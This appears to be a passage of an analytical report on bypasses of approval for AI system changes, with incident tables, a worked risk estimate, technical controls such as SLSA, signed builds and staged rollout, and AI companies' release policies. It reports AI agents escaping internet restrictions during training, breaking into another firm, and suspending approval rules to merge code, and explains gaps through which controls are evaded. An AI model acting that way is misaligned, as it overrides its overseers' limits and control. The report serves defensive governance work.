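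Some recent cases involve models that escaped restrictions during training or testing. In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). A month earlier, Tilo (2026) reported in *Meta discloses another AI model that went rogue* that a Meta model had gone online and hacked another firm. Anthropic attributed other incidents to failures in its testing environments (Simmons, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone skipped a required sign-off in any of these cases, so a strict count of bypasses would leave them out. The table includes the OpenAI and Meta escapes because they show how long it can take a company to stop an agent.

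| Case | Who bypassed approval or a restriction | What changed | Harm | Time to detection, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google self-driving cars, by 2011 | Engineer (alleged) | Limits on where the cars could drive | One severe injury (alleged) | – |
| Grok, February 2025 | Engineer, according to xAI | System prompt | Chatbot told to ignore some criticism of Musk and Trump | Unknown; users found it |
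| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Probably management | Model that the public was using | None confirmed | Unknown; OpenAI's directors learned by accident |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unclear | System prompt | Political claims in unrelated answers | Same day; users noticed |
| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | Agent; Amazon blames an engineer's access settings | Live cloud environment | 13-hour interruption | – |
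| Meta, March 2026 | Agent, which posted advice that an employee followed | Access to internal data | Data exposed to unauthorised staff | Exposure lasted nearly two hours |
| Anthropic's fault-finding agent | Agent (attempt only) | Proposed code repair | None | Before deployment |
| Bashi AI, September to October 2026 | Agents using the technical lead's account | 17 code merges | None reported | 16 came under a recorded emergency |
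| Meta, disclosed August 2026 | Agent | Internet access | Break-in at another firm | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agent | Internet access during training | Agent reached a public chatbot | 15 minutes |

These cases are good evidence that bypasses can happen in several ways, and that one prompt edit can affect users within hours. They can't show whether engineers or managers bypass approval more often, because some bypasses, such as the edits to Grok's prompt, are much easier to notice than others. Agents account for more than half of the cases in the table, but companies may be more willing to describe an agent's mistake than a manager's decision to ignore a safety board.

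The table leaves out GPT-4 Turbo because nobody has shown that it was released without its safety review. It also omits failures with no known bypass, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o and Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025. Those failures did at least as much damage as the two prompt edits, so a company that prevented every bypass could still release something harmful.

### A worked estimate

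The cases don't give a rate, but a simple formula at least identifies what someone would need to measure:

*Unsafe unapproved releases a year = changes a year × share that skip approval × share of those that are unsafe × share of the unsafe ones not caught in time*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes 10,000 changes a year, 0.1% of them skip approval, 5% of those are unsafe, and 40% of the unsafe ones aren't caught in time. Ten changes a year would skip approval, and an average of 0.5 would be unsafe. The company would therefore average 0.2 unsafe unapproved releases a year, or one every five years.

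If 1% of changes skipped approval and everything else stayed the same, there would be two such releases a year. Assuming they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year would rise from about 18% to about 86%.

The estimate is very sensitive to its four inputs. If each were three times too low, the estimate would be 81 times too low. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but nobody knows the inputs well enough to rely on that.

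The invented shares also don't work for every company. At 30,000 merges a day, they imply that Anthropic has more than 200 unsafe, unapproved releases a year, which is hard to believe. Most merges presumably can't make an AI system unsafe, so a useful estimate would count only those that could, such as edits to a safety filter or an agent's permissions.

### Changes that nobody reviewed

No large study seems to have measured how often people skip a required approval. The closest evidence comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 2.5 million pull requests in 2,860 public GitHub repositories that used coding agents. By February 2026, about 12% of merged agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review, down from more than half in mid-2025. The figure for pull requests written by people stayed at about 14%.

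Those percentages pool all the pull requests, so busy projects dominate them. When the researchers gave every project equal weight and averaged over the whole period, 34.5% of agent-written and 30.5% of human-written pull requests were merged without human review. Many public projects don't require review, so neither pair of figures is a bypass rate. In a typical project, the share merged without review was close to zero in any given month, so a minority of projects account for most of the unreviewed merges.

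The study also counted people as human reviewers if they commented on work their own agent had written. Only about 25% of agent-written pull requests involved anyone else, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If separation of duties requires a second person, agent-written code had much less independent review than the 12% figure suggests.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but agents alone had done 58% of those reviews. People were therefore recorded as helping to review about 30% of all agent-written pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written pull requests and found no sign in 79% of them that a reviewer had requested or made changes. In both studies, someone may have read the code carefully without leaving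 a record.

Bashi AI had a rule requiring approval, but agents initially suspended it. During that period, 17 of 57 merges into the main or production version lacked prior approval. In the two weeks after the team began leaving the rule on, every merge into the main version had prior approval. The worked example's 0.1% could therefore be far too low for a company with weak enforcement and too high for one whose software blocks unapproved changes.

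An approval doesn't prove that anyone checked the change. Before Vercel let agents approve low-risk changes, people approved more than half of its pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Some of those changes may have been simple enough to check that quickly.

### How often changes go wrong

The best large source on failed changes is an analysis by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of more than a million production changes that a sample of banks and other financial firms made in 2019. The firms made an average of 35,000 changes each, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 1.6% of changes caused an incident, and that 14% of those incidents affected customers. So roughly one change in 450 caused an incident that affected customers.

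The incident rate for major changes was 3.8%, even though change advisory boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. The law firm Simmons & Simmons (2021) reports in *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* that the FCA suggested the boards might be acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality.

Emergency changes can go ahead without the usual rigorous checks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's (2021) summary of the review. Only 1.5% of them caused an incident, slightly less than average. People may take more care in an emergency, or staff may not record a new failure separately because an incident is often already open. The 1.5% rate is therefore not good evidence that skipping the normal checks is safe, especially as these emergency changes were permitted rather than secret.

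The FCA figures don't show how many changes were unauthorised. They also count technical incidents, such as bank software failures, which don't necessarily endanger anybody. Unsafe AI behaviour can occur without a technical incident, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice while its servers are working normally.

Newer figures from software companies cover fewer changes. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents after 500 merges that AI had approved. If those merges were typical and independent, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6%.

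At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, code merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as engineers used more AI. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents rose roughly in proportion. If that pattern holds at AI companies, they could have more unsafe releases because they make more changes, even if engineers become no more careless.

### Whether anyone catches the change in time

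A change that skips approval may still face automated tests and monitoring. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. All of those bugs had escaped earlier checks, so they were probably harder to find than average.

A company can also notice a problem and fail to stop it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape in September within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In the formula, a company catches a change "in time" only if someone stops it before it does serious harm. An agent may delete a database in a few minutes, while a rude chatbot could run for an hour without doing much lasting damage.

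### Careless and malicious insiders

Statistics on data breaches give some idea of people's motives. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an analysis each year, and its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. It includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

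Miscellaneous errors accounted for 8% of breaches, and privilege misuse, mostly deliberate abuse of legitimate access, accounted for 3%. In the 2024 edition, the figures were 25% and 8%, according to the Verizon summary. ASIS's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* reports that insiders were involved in 35% of the breaches in that edition and 73% of those cases were errors.

Errors were therefore about three times as common as misuse in both editions. If unapproved AI changes follow the same pattern, most will come from people who mean no harm. But these are shares of breaches, not of employees or changes, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a particular engineer is to do something reckless. The fall from 25% to 8% also doesn't show that employees became more careful, because intrusions by hackers grew from 36% to 61% of breaches over the same editions.

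### Why the factors can't be measured separately

The formula works even if its factors are related, as long as each share is calculated from the right group of changes. The unsafe share must be calculated from changes that skipped approval, and the uncaught share from the unsafe changes in that group. Most published figures cover all changes, so using them could give a badly wrong answer.

Engineers who expect a reviewer to object have more reason to avoid review, so unapproved changes may be more dangerous than average. If these engineers also avoid the tests, the company is less likely to catch the problem. But people may skip review mostly for trivial work. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, projects that sometimes skipped review merged 69% of agent-written tests without it, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes. This suggests that developers chose what to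 review partly by risk.

Companies with one weak control may well have others, so multiplying average rates can underestimate the number of unsafe releases. Suppose two companies each make 10,000 changes a year. The careful one has the same rates as the worked example, which gives 0.2 unsafe unapproved releases a year. At the careless one, 1.9% of changes skip approval, 15% of those are unsafe, and 80% of the unsafe ones are not caught in time, which gives 22.8 such releases a year. The true average is 11.5 per company, but averaging each factor across the two companies and then multiplying the averages gives only 6.

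### How likely each kind of bypass is

A lone engineer who bypasses approval is most likely to change a prompt or setting. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all ran major chatbots in 2025 and 2026, which gives almost ten company-years. The two known unapproved edits to Grok therefore give a rate of about 0.2 per company-year. This rate matches the worked example only by coincidence, and it leaves out any edits the public never noticed. Both edits happened at xAI, so the average probably understates the risk at a company with loose controls and may overstate it elsewhere. A company that lets many people edit a live prompt without review should expect an unauthorised edit within a few years, though most will probably be embarrassing rather than dangerous.

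Bypasses involving agent permissions are probably already more common. In a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, 31% said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports a UK figure of 53%. The poll was done for Dataiku, which sells AI software. Breaking a policy doesn't always mean skipping an approval, and the percentages count executives, not incidents, so someone who saw one minor incident counts the same as someone who saw fifty. Still, companies with many agents should expect some unauthorised actions every year, and the harm will depend heavily on what the agents can access.

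The public evidence is too weak to estimate how often engineers bypass approval to use an unreleased model internally, because a bypass could easily stay hidden. Small violations, such as an employee running a model without the required monitoring, seem likely at any large AI company that doesn't block them technically. It is much less clear how often such a violation would be dangerous, because that depends on what the model can do and whether it would try to cause harm.

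A lone engineer is very unlikely to launch a frontier model publicly as a normal product, because a launch takes several teams. This has not happened in any of the public cases. Management could more plausibly launch a model without approval, as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India suggests. Launches are also rare, so even a fairly high chance of skipping review leads to few bypasses. A company with ten launches a year and a 1% chance of skipping review on each would average one unapproved launch a decade.

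## Which technical controls stop one person

A lone engineer who bypasses approval is most likely to change a prompt or a setting, so a prompt edit is a good test of technical controls. Suppose Dana, an engineer at a chatbot company, thinks the product refuses too many medical questions and decides to soften a line of the live system prompt without asking anyone. Her new wording would lead the chatbot to give confident and sometimes dangerous advice about doses. Whether anything stops her depends largely on where the company keeps the prompt and how she tries to change it.

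### Required review on shared code

If the prompt is in the company's code repository, a GitHub rule requiring approvals can stop Dana from merging her edit alone into a protected branch, such as the main version of the code. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the approvals must come from people with write access, and the company can require one from a designated owner of the file.

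Several of the stronger protections are optional, so a company that turns on only the basic rule may be less safe than it thinks. Dana could ask a colleague to approve a spelling correction and then add the medical line before merging. GitHub can cancel an approval when the change is altered, or require someone else to approve the latest version, but an administrator has to select these settings. Anyone with write access can also mark a required test as passed, unless the company restricts that result to a particular app. By default, the rules don't apply to administrators.

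SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software against tampering, is stricter. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for source code. Level 1 requires a system that tracks versions. Level 2 adds a reliable history of who changed what, and level 3 adds technical enforcement of the organisation's own rules. Level 4 also requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. Their approval must cover the final version, which rules out Dana's spelling trick. SLSA (2025) announced these levels in November 2025, as part of version 1.2.

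The standard also covers controls that someone briefly switches off. A company can claim that a control protects its code only from when the control began running continuously, and any change made during a lapse resets that claim. An administrator who suspends a control, merges a change and restores the control, as a script did in ten seconds at Bashi AI, should therefore leave a gap in the record. The gap will be visible only if the administrator can't edit that record.

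One person can also avoid review by using its exceptions. In one example from SLSA, a company requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it defines as any file whose name ends in ".md". An attacker hides a malicious program in a file called help.md. This loophole may be even wider at an AI company, because a system prompt is ordinary written language and could easily be in such a file already, so Dana wouldn't have to disguise anything.

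Organisations may also exempt trusted bots from review, as long as no single person can influence the bot's identity or code. If Dana controls a bot that can approve changes, she effectively has two accounts, like the technical lead whose agents approved each other's work. The standard suggests barring bots from writing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviewers when bots take part.

### Signed records of how software was built

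Code review protects the repository, but Dana could copy the code, change the prompt in her copy, and use that copy to build the program that users interact with.

A signed build record, like the certificates that Google's build system issues, would expose this. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the program, which no longer matches if anyone alters the program afterwards. Software checks the record against what the company expects, and rejects a program built from an unofficial copy of the code or from an experimental branch that has no review rule. It can also reject a program built from the official code with unofficial settings, which would catch Dana if she supplied her new prompt as a build option.

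The build record is trustworthy only if the person who requests the build can't write it. At level 2 and above on SLSA's separate scale for builds, a trusted part of the build system produces almost all of the record. Level 3 adds protection against determined attackers trying to break into that part.

Unless someone checks a build record before release, it will only help investigators afterwards. It can also accurately describe a bad change, for instance if a tired colleague approved Dana's edit. SLSA also doesn't protect against a producer that intends harm, so it wouldn't help if Dana's employer wanted the dangerous prompt.

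### Release software that refuses unreviewed code

Google's deployment check, Binary Authorization for Borg, uses a program's build record to decide whether it can run. Programs in Google's data centres need cryptographic credentials to reach user data or other services. Borg, the system that starts these programs, issues the credentials only if a program meets the policy for its service. By default, the policy accepts only code from an agreed place in the repository, so Dana couldn't launch her own version of a protected service.

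She couldn't quietly relax the policy either, because Google treats an edit to the policy as a code change that needs review. The system also rechecks running programs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners if one no longer complies, but this check doesn't shut the program down.

Google's system doesn't apply its strict policy to every service. Services without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or none, and others can get an exception in rare cases. This makes sense for a system designed to protect user data, but access to data is a poor guide to which AI changes are dangerous. A chatbot with no access to customer records can still recommend a lethal dose of a drug. An AI company that copied Google's system would need to add a test for whether a service can affect what a model says or does.

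Checking where software came from doesn't stop an engineer from shutting a service down or restoring an old version with a known flaw, as Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) point out in *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk about Google's production systems. If a colleague approved a more permissive prompt for the chatbot in March, Dana could restore that version, and it might pass every check.

### Why prompts and settings escape

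These controls work best when the prompt is part of the program or its launch settings. But a team that changes the wording several times a day may prefer to keep the prompt in a database and have the chatbot fetch it while running. The build record then doesn't contain the prompt, and the launch check finishes before the chatbot loads it. Dana can edit the prompt in the database, and the chatbot will use her version while the program's signature remains valid.

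Cloudflare had a similar gap, because its configuration changes skipped the staged checks for software. Cloudflare calls the speed of these changes a feature, because it lets staff react quickly, but concedes that this speed is rarely needed. The gap led to two outages in late 2025. The first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). The second, 17 days later, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes Cloudflare's chief technology officer, who said after the second outage that containing such changes "remains our first priority". Cloudflare had apparently understood the problem after the first outage, but hadn't had time to fix it.

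Even when prompts are stored with the code, their history can be hard to follow. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public software projects. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in the notes attached to their code updates, and some of those notes said little more than "Tweak prompts". An investigator who searched the notes for prompt changes would miss most of them. Companies with millions of users may keep better notes than these open-source projects. However, the study covered only prompts written into code files, and those kept in separate databases may be even harder to trace.

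Tafreshipour and colleagues also explain that prompts don't fit the usual categories of software, because a prompt both describes what the software should do and makes the software do it. A company's rules for "code" may therefore accidentally leave out prompts.

xAI did review prompt changes, by its own account, but someone got round the process in May 2025. One possibility is that the live service accepted text that hadn't come from the reviewed repository. A company could close that gap by having its review system sign each approved prompt, and by programming the chatbot to reject any prompt without a valid signature. Dana could still type whatever she liked into the database, but the chatbot wouldn't use it.

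### Removing direct access to production

A company can also take away Dana's ability to edit the live system. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a rule that every change to a live system must be made by automation, pass a software check first, or use an emergency route that leaves a record.

People who see the lone engineer as a serious danger are not the only ones who worry about how many people have access. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one is just under 1.4% for a team of 14 running one service, and more than 75% for the 1,400 engineers running 100 such services.

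Under this arrangement, Dana has no standing access to the prompt database. She sends her edit to a proxy, a program that can make certain changes on an engineer's behalf. The proxy contacts an approval service, which notifies the people allowed to approve the edit. Once one of them has read the request and agreed, the proxy makes the change and records who asked for it, what it was and why. The proxy can also limit how much an engineer changes at once. The talk argues that production changes should require peer review, as code changes already do.

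Two-person approval stops Dana if her colleague reads the new wording and sees the danger, but delays her by only a couple of minutes if he's busy and clicks "approve". The arrangement also gives a lot of power to the people who run the proxy and write the automation, so they need similar restrictions. Czapiński and Wolafka accept that automation makes mistakes too, but argue that these are easier to deal with because a company has to fix a program only once, whereas it has to keep training new engineers.

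Google examined a sample of its outage reports and estimated that these tools could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages within the project's scope, with savings much larger than the cost of adoption. The slides don't give the sample size, and the speakers were promoting the approach. The estimate concerns outages, and many of those it is meant to cover are accidents, such as typing the wrong name for a group of machines, so it doesn't show how many deliberate bypasses or unsafe prompts the tools would stop.

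### Staged release and automatic rollback

If Dana's edit gets through anyway, a staged release can limit how many people it affects. Under Cloudflare's system for software, each team must define in advance which measurements show that a release is failing, how the release will spread, and what to do if it fails. A chatbot company could do the same with prompts, sending each new one to employees first and then to 1% of users. If the measurements got worse, the software would restore the old prompt.

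It's hard to choose measurements that would catch Dana's mistake. If a program crashes, the number of errors rises almost immediately, but a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may respond quickly and politely, and its users may rate the answers highly.

Rare harms are particularly hard to detect during a staged release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chatbot has a million conversations an hour and Dana's prompt causes a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000. If everyone gets the prompt at once, it will cause about 100 dangerous answers an hour. If only 1% of users get it, it will cause an average of one an hour, with a 37% chance of none in the first hour. The staged release reduces the harm a hundredfold, but leaves almost nothing for monitoring to detect. The company would do better to test the new prompt on thousands of medical questions before releasing it to any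 users.

For ordinary failures, the evidence for staged release is fairly good. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues) describes how Google put a layer of software between its engineers' tools and its data-centre networks, so that reliability wouldn't depend on "the good intentions of every engineer and operator". Normal changes have to go through this layer, which limits how many networks can change at once, monitors their health, and halts the work if something goes wrong. For many kinds of work, it also blocks the change until traffic has moved away from the equipment.

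In one case, a bug put a mistake into the plans for all of these networks, and automated tools immediately tried to apply it everywhere. The layer let only a few changes through and raised an alert about the growing backlog. No engineer had touched the networks directly, so a ban on manual changes wouldn't have helped.

The team reviewed the significant network outages that operational changes triggered between 2018 and 2022. It judged that the system had prevented or reduced 84% of them, or would have if it had been in place. After adjusting for the size of the network, serious incidents of this kind were 73% less frequent in 2022 than in 2018, and their total duration was 82% lower.

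Those figures probably reflect a real improvement, though the team acknowledges that it can't prove what caused it, because Google's customers wouldn't have tolerated an experiment that left some networks unprotected and the company introduced the system's features gradually. Starting the comparison in 2019 instead of 2018 would have made the improvement look larger, since 2019 had more than twice as many incidents. The rate then fell sharply in 2020 and stayed low. The 84% is less certain because it depends on hindsight judgements by a team that included the system's developers. It also can't be compared directly with the 13% estimate, which covers different outages and tools.

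### Knight Capital's missed server

The failure of the American stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 is a well-documented example of what can happen without such controls. The cause was an error, and nobody bypassed a check, because Knight had no rule requiring one for this kind of deployment. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, shows which checks could have caught the mistake.

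Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. From 27 July, its staff installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. A technician forgot to copy it to one of them. No second technician reviewed the work, and nobody noticed the missing code.

The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On seven servers this setting now started the new function, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

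From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Over the next 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that would stop the trading. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million. Without admitting or denying most of the findings, it later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under its market access rule.

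The regulator concluded that "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have prevented the disaster. An automated check would be better, because it could compare every server with the approved version and block the new feature until they all matched. Ordinary code review wouldn't have been enough, since the new code worked correctly wherever Knight had installed it.

The staged installation didn't help because the dangerous function stayed dormant until the new trading programme began. A staged release only tests what people use during each stage. If no one in the first 1% of users asks about doses, Dana's prompt will look safe. Rollback can also make things worse if the old version doesn't work properly with other changes, so a company should test its rollback as well as its release.

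xAI also blamed leftover instructions for Grok's failure in July 2025. Engadget reports that the company afterwards removed the old code and restructured the system. Companies can reduce this risk by deleting old prompts from live systems, while keeping copies in an archive for investigators.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could fail in similar ways. An AI company that responds to a bad prompt edit only by tightening its review of prompts may be making the same mistake.

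### Emergency access that leaves a record

Strict controls can also obstruct people who are trying to fix an outage. Beekley (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, explains that automation can't handle every situation, especially during an incident, so Google keeps routes for manual changes. (SREs are site reliability engineers, who keep services running.)

At Google, a developer can use an emergency flag to override the check that normally blocks unreviewed programs. The developer must give a reason, which the system logs with a reference to a copy of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. If Dana had access to a similar override, she could claim that users urgently needed medical information, and the system would log her edit but let it go live. The prospect of explaining herself to the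 security team might make her reconsider.

The record helps only if someone reads it promptly. Knight's 97 emails show how easily staff can ignore automatic messages. The separate notice to the security team is also important, because Google's daily recheck for programs launched through the emergency route notifies the service's owners, who in Dana's case might be her own team.

Czapiński and Wolafka suggest measuring how often teams use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. Frequent use of this kind could mean that a team has got into a bad habit, or that the normal process is too slow. If emergency tools are used very rarely, people may not notice that they have stopped working. Liu and colleagues report that Google deals with this by regularly testing its emergency network tools on a small scale and building them from the same components as its everyday tools.

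Emergency edits could also expire. If nobody else approved Dana's prompt within, say, four hours, the system would restore the last reviewed version. That would limit the damage if someone misused the emergency process, though Knight's experience suggests testing that version before restoring it.

### What two signatures cannot prove

Software can confirm that two accounts approved a change, but not that two people thought about it. SLSA lists collusion between trusted colleagues and "rubber stamping" by reviewers among the threats it doesn't currently address. A company can make collusion harder by requiring more reviewers or more senior ones, but the standard warns of diminishing returns. Extra reviewers may encourage rubber-stamping if each assumes that another has read the change carefully.

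The standard also doesn't address dangerous changes that look harmless, and prompt edits are especially likely to be of this kind. Dana might delete a single word, and even an attentive colleague could fail to predict how that would affect the answers to thousands of different medical questions. Automatic tests that Dana can't switch off would probably help more than a third reviewer.

The usual safeguards against administrators switching off controls are to limit the number of administrators, require a second person to approve rule changes, and keep logs that administrators can't delete. A company with three engineers may struggle to do all this, but it can at least automatically alert someone else whenever an administrator suspends a rule.

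The table shows what each control would do if it applied to the company's prompts. If Dana can edit those prompts directly in a live database, required review, build records and launch checks won't affect her.

| Control | Well-meant edit without asking | Routine workaround | Misused emergency route | Deliberate sabotage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required review | Stops it | Stops it, unless the file type is exempt | Little effect if the route skips review | Stops an obvious change by one person | Collusion, rubber-stamping, administrators who suspend the rule |
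| Signed build records | Record it | Record it | Record it if staff use the normal build system | Expose unofficial code | Nobody checks the record |
| Launch check for unreviewed code | Stops it | Stops it, unless the service is exempt | Allows and logs it | Stops unreviewed code, but may allow a flawed old version | Collusion or rubber-stamping at the review stage, administrators who grant exemptions |
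| Two-person approval for live changes | Stops or delays it | Stops or delays it | Little effect if the route waives approval | Stops one person acting alone | Collusion, rubber-stamping |
| No standing access | Stops direct edits | Stops direct edits | Delays it until someone grants access | Reduces the number of people who could do it | Administrators who grant access or control the automation |
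| Staged release and rollback | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, unless the route skips the stages | Limits obvious harm | Harm that the measurements miss, administrators who turn off the stages |
| Logged emergency access | Records it if the engineer uses this route | Reveals repeated use | Records it | Records it and may deter it | Nobody reads the log, or an administrator can alter it |

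## What AI companies have in place

The largest AI companies have published much more about how they approve new models than about how they approve the small changes one engineer can make. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with Californian and European law on the most capable models. It covers severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, and never mentions system prompts. An unapproved edit that led a chatbot to give bad advice about doses could hurt many people without causing harm on that scale.

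A company can have an impressive procedure for launches but weak control over prompts. Companies' published documents mix rules that staff are supposed to follow with rules that software enforces, and outsiders have checked few of these rules.

### Who approves a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates has the final say. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy since April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation or decide without waiting for it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The May 2026 framework also requires a written explanation of why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make them unacceptable.

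This constrains engineers strongly but a chief executive only weakly. The written justification helps a little, because staff can ask to see it. Mira Murati had to ask the general counsel whether GPT-4 Turbo really was exempt from review.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, to decide together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. It also allowed staff to report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously.

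*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise, and Anthropic calls the July 2026 version a "voluntary framework". Managers who find such a policy inconvenient can change it instead of bypassing it.

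Outside oversight of Anthropic has been slightly stronger since April 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, can now request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. But the Trust can't stop a launch just by asking for a review.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The table below gives the approval arrangements for six of these companies, taken from each company's own framework. Some may have changed since the date shown.

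| Company and date of policy | Who decides on a release | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group normally makes a recommendation first |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards must match the model's abilities |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Company governance bodies | A written safety argument once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability |
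| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff must argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk |
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior leaders | No release of a model that stays above "moderate" risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Less clear; the company planned to put particular people in charge of each major risk | Scores on safety benchmarks |

Senior managers make almost all of these decisions, and they usually also want the launch to happen. One advantage of xAI's reliance on benchmark scores is that managers can't easily dispute them. But the scores only help if someone runs the benchmark, and nobody is likely to rerun a biological weapons test after a one-line edit to Grok's prompt.

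A company can also bypass a joint safety board, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI.

### Before staff can use a model

In 2025 there was almost no public evidence about how AI companies approved internal use. OpenAI has since published the most detail. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

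During research, OpenAI keeps a model in isolated computer systems because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. An employee who started using the model for ordinary work early could expose all of those systems to it before testing was finished.

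Before a new model is used more widely inside OpenAI, staff test whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the new model. OpenAI also turns on the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. OpenAI describes a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before broader internal deployment of Astra, one of its most capable models.

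The published descriptions don't make clear whether software enforces this gate or OpenAI simply expects staff to respect it. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, but not necessarily all of them.

OpenAI is also trying to move approval earlier, into training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on repeated attempts. OpenAI was still writing the framework when it published the paper in September 2026, and it described full safety cases as an aspiration.

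Other companies have taken partial steps to review internal use of their models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it said it had not done for any earlier model. A day is not long to study a new model, but the review at least requires a decision after training and before wide internal use.

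### What stops one employee

Companies describe their protections for model weights more precisely than their protections for anything else. The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
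- Level 3: cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: most operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5: those agencies' highest-priority operations.

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at level 3, so a company that aims for level 2 promises no protection against its own employees. Google DeepMind uses these levels directly and recommends higher ones for models with more dangerous abilities.

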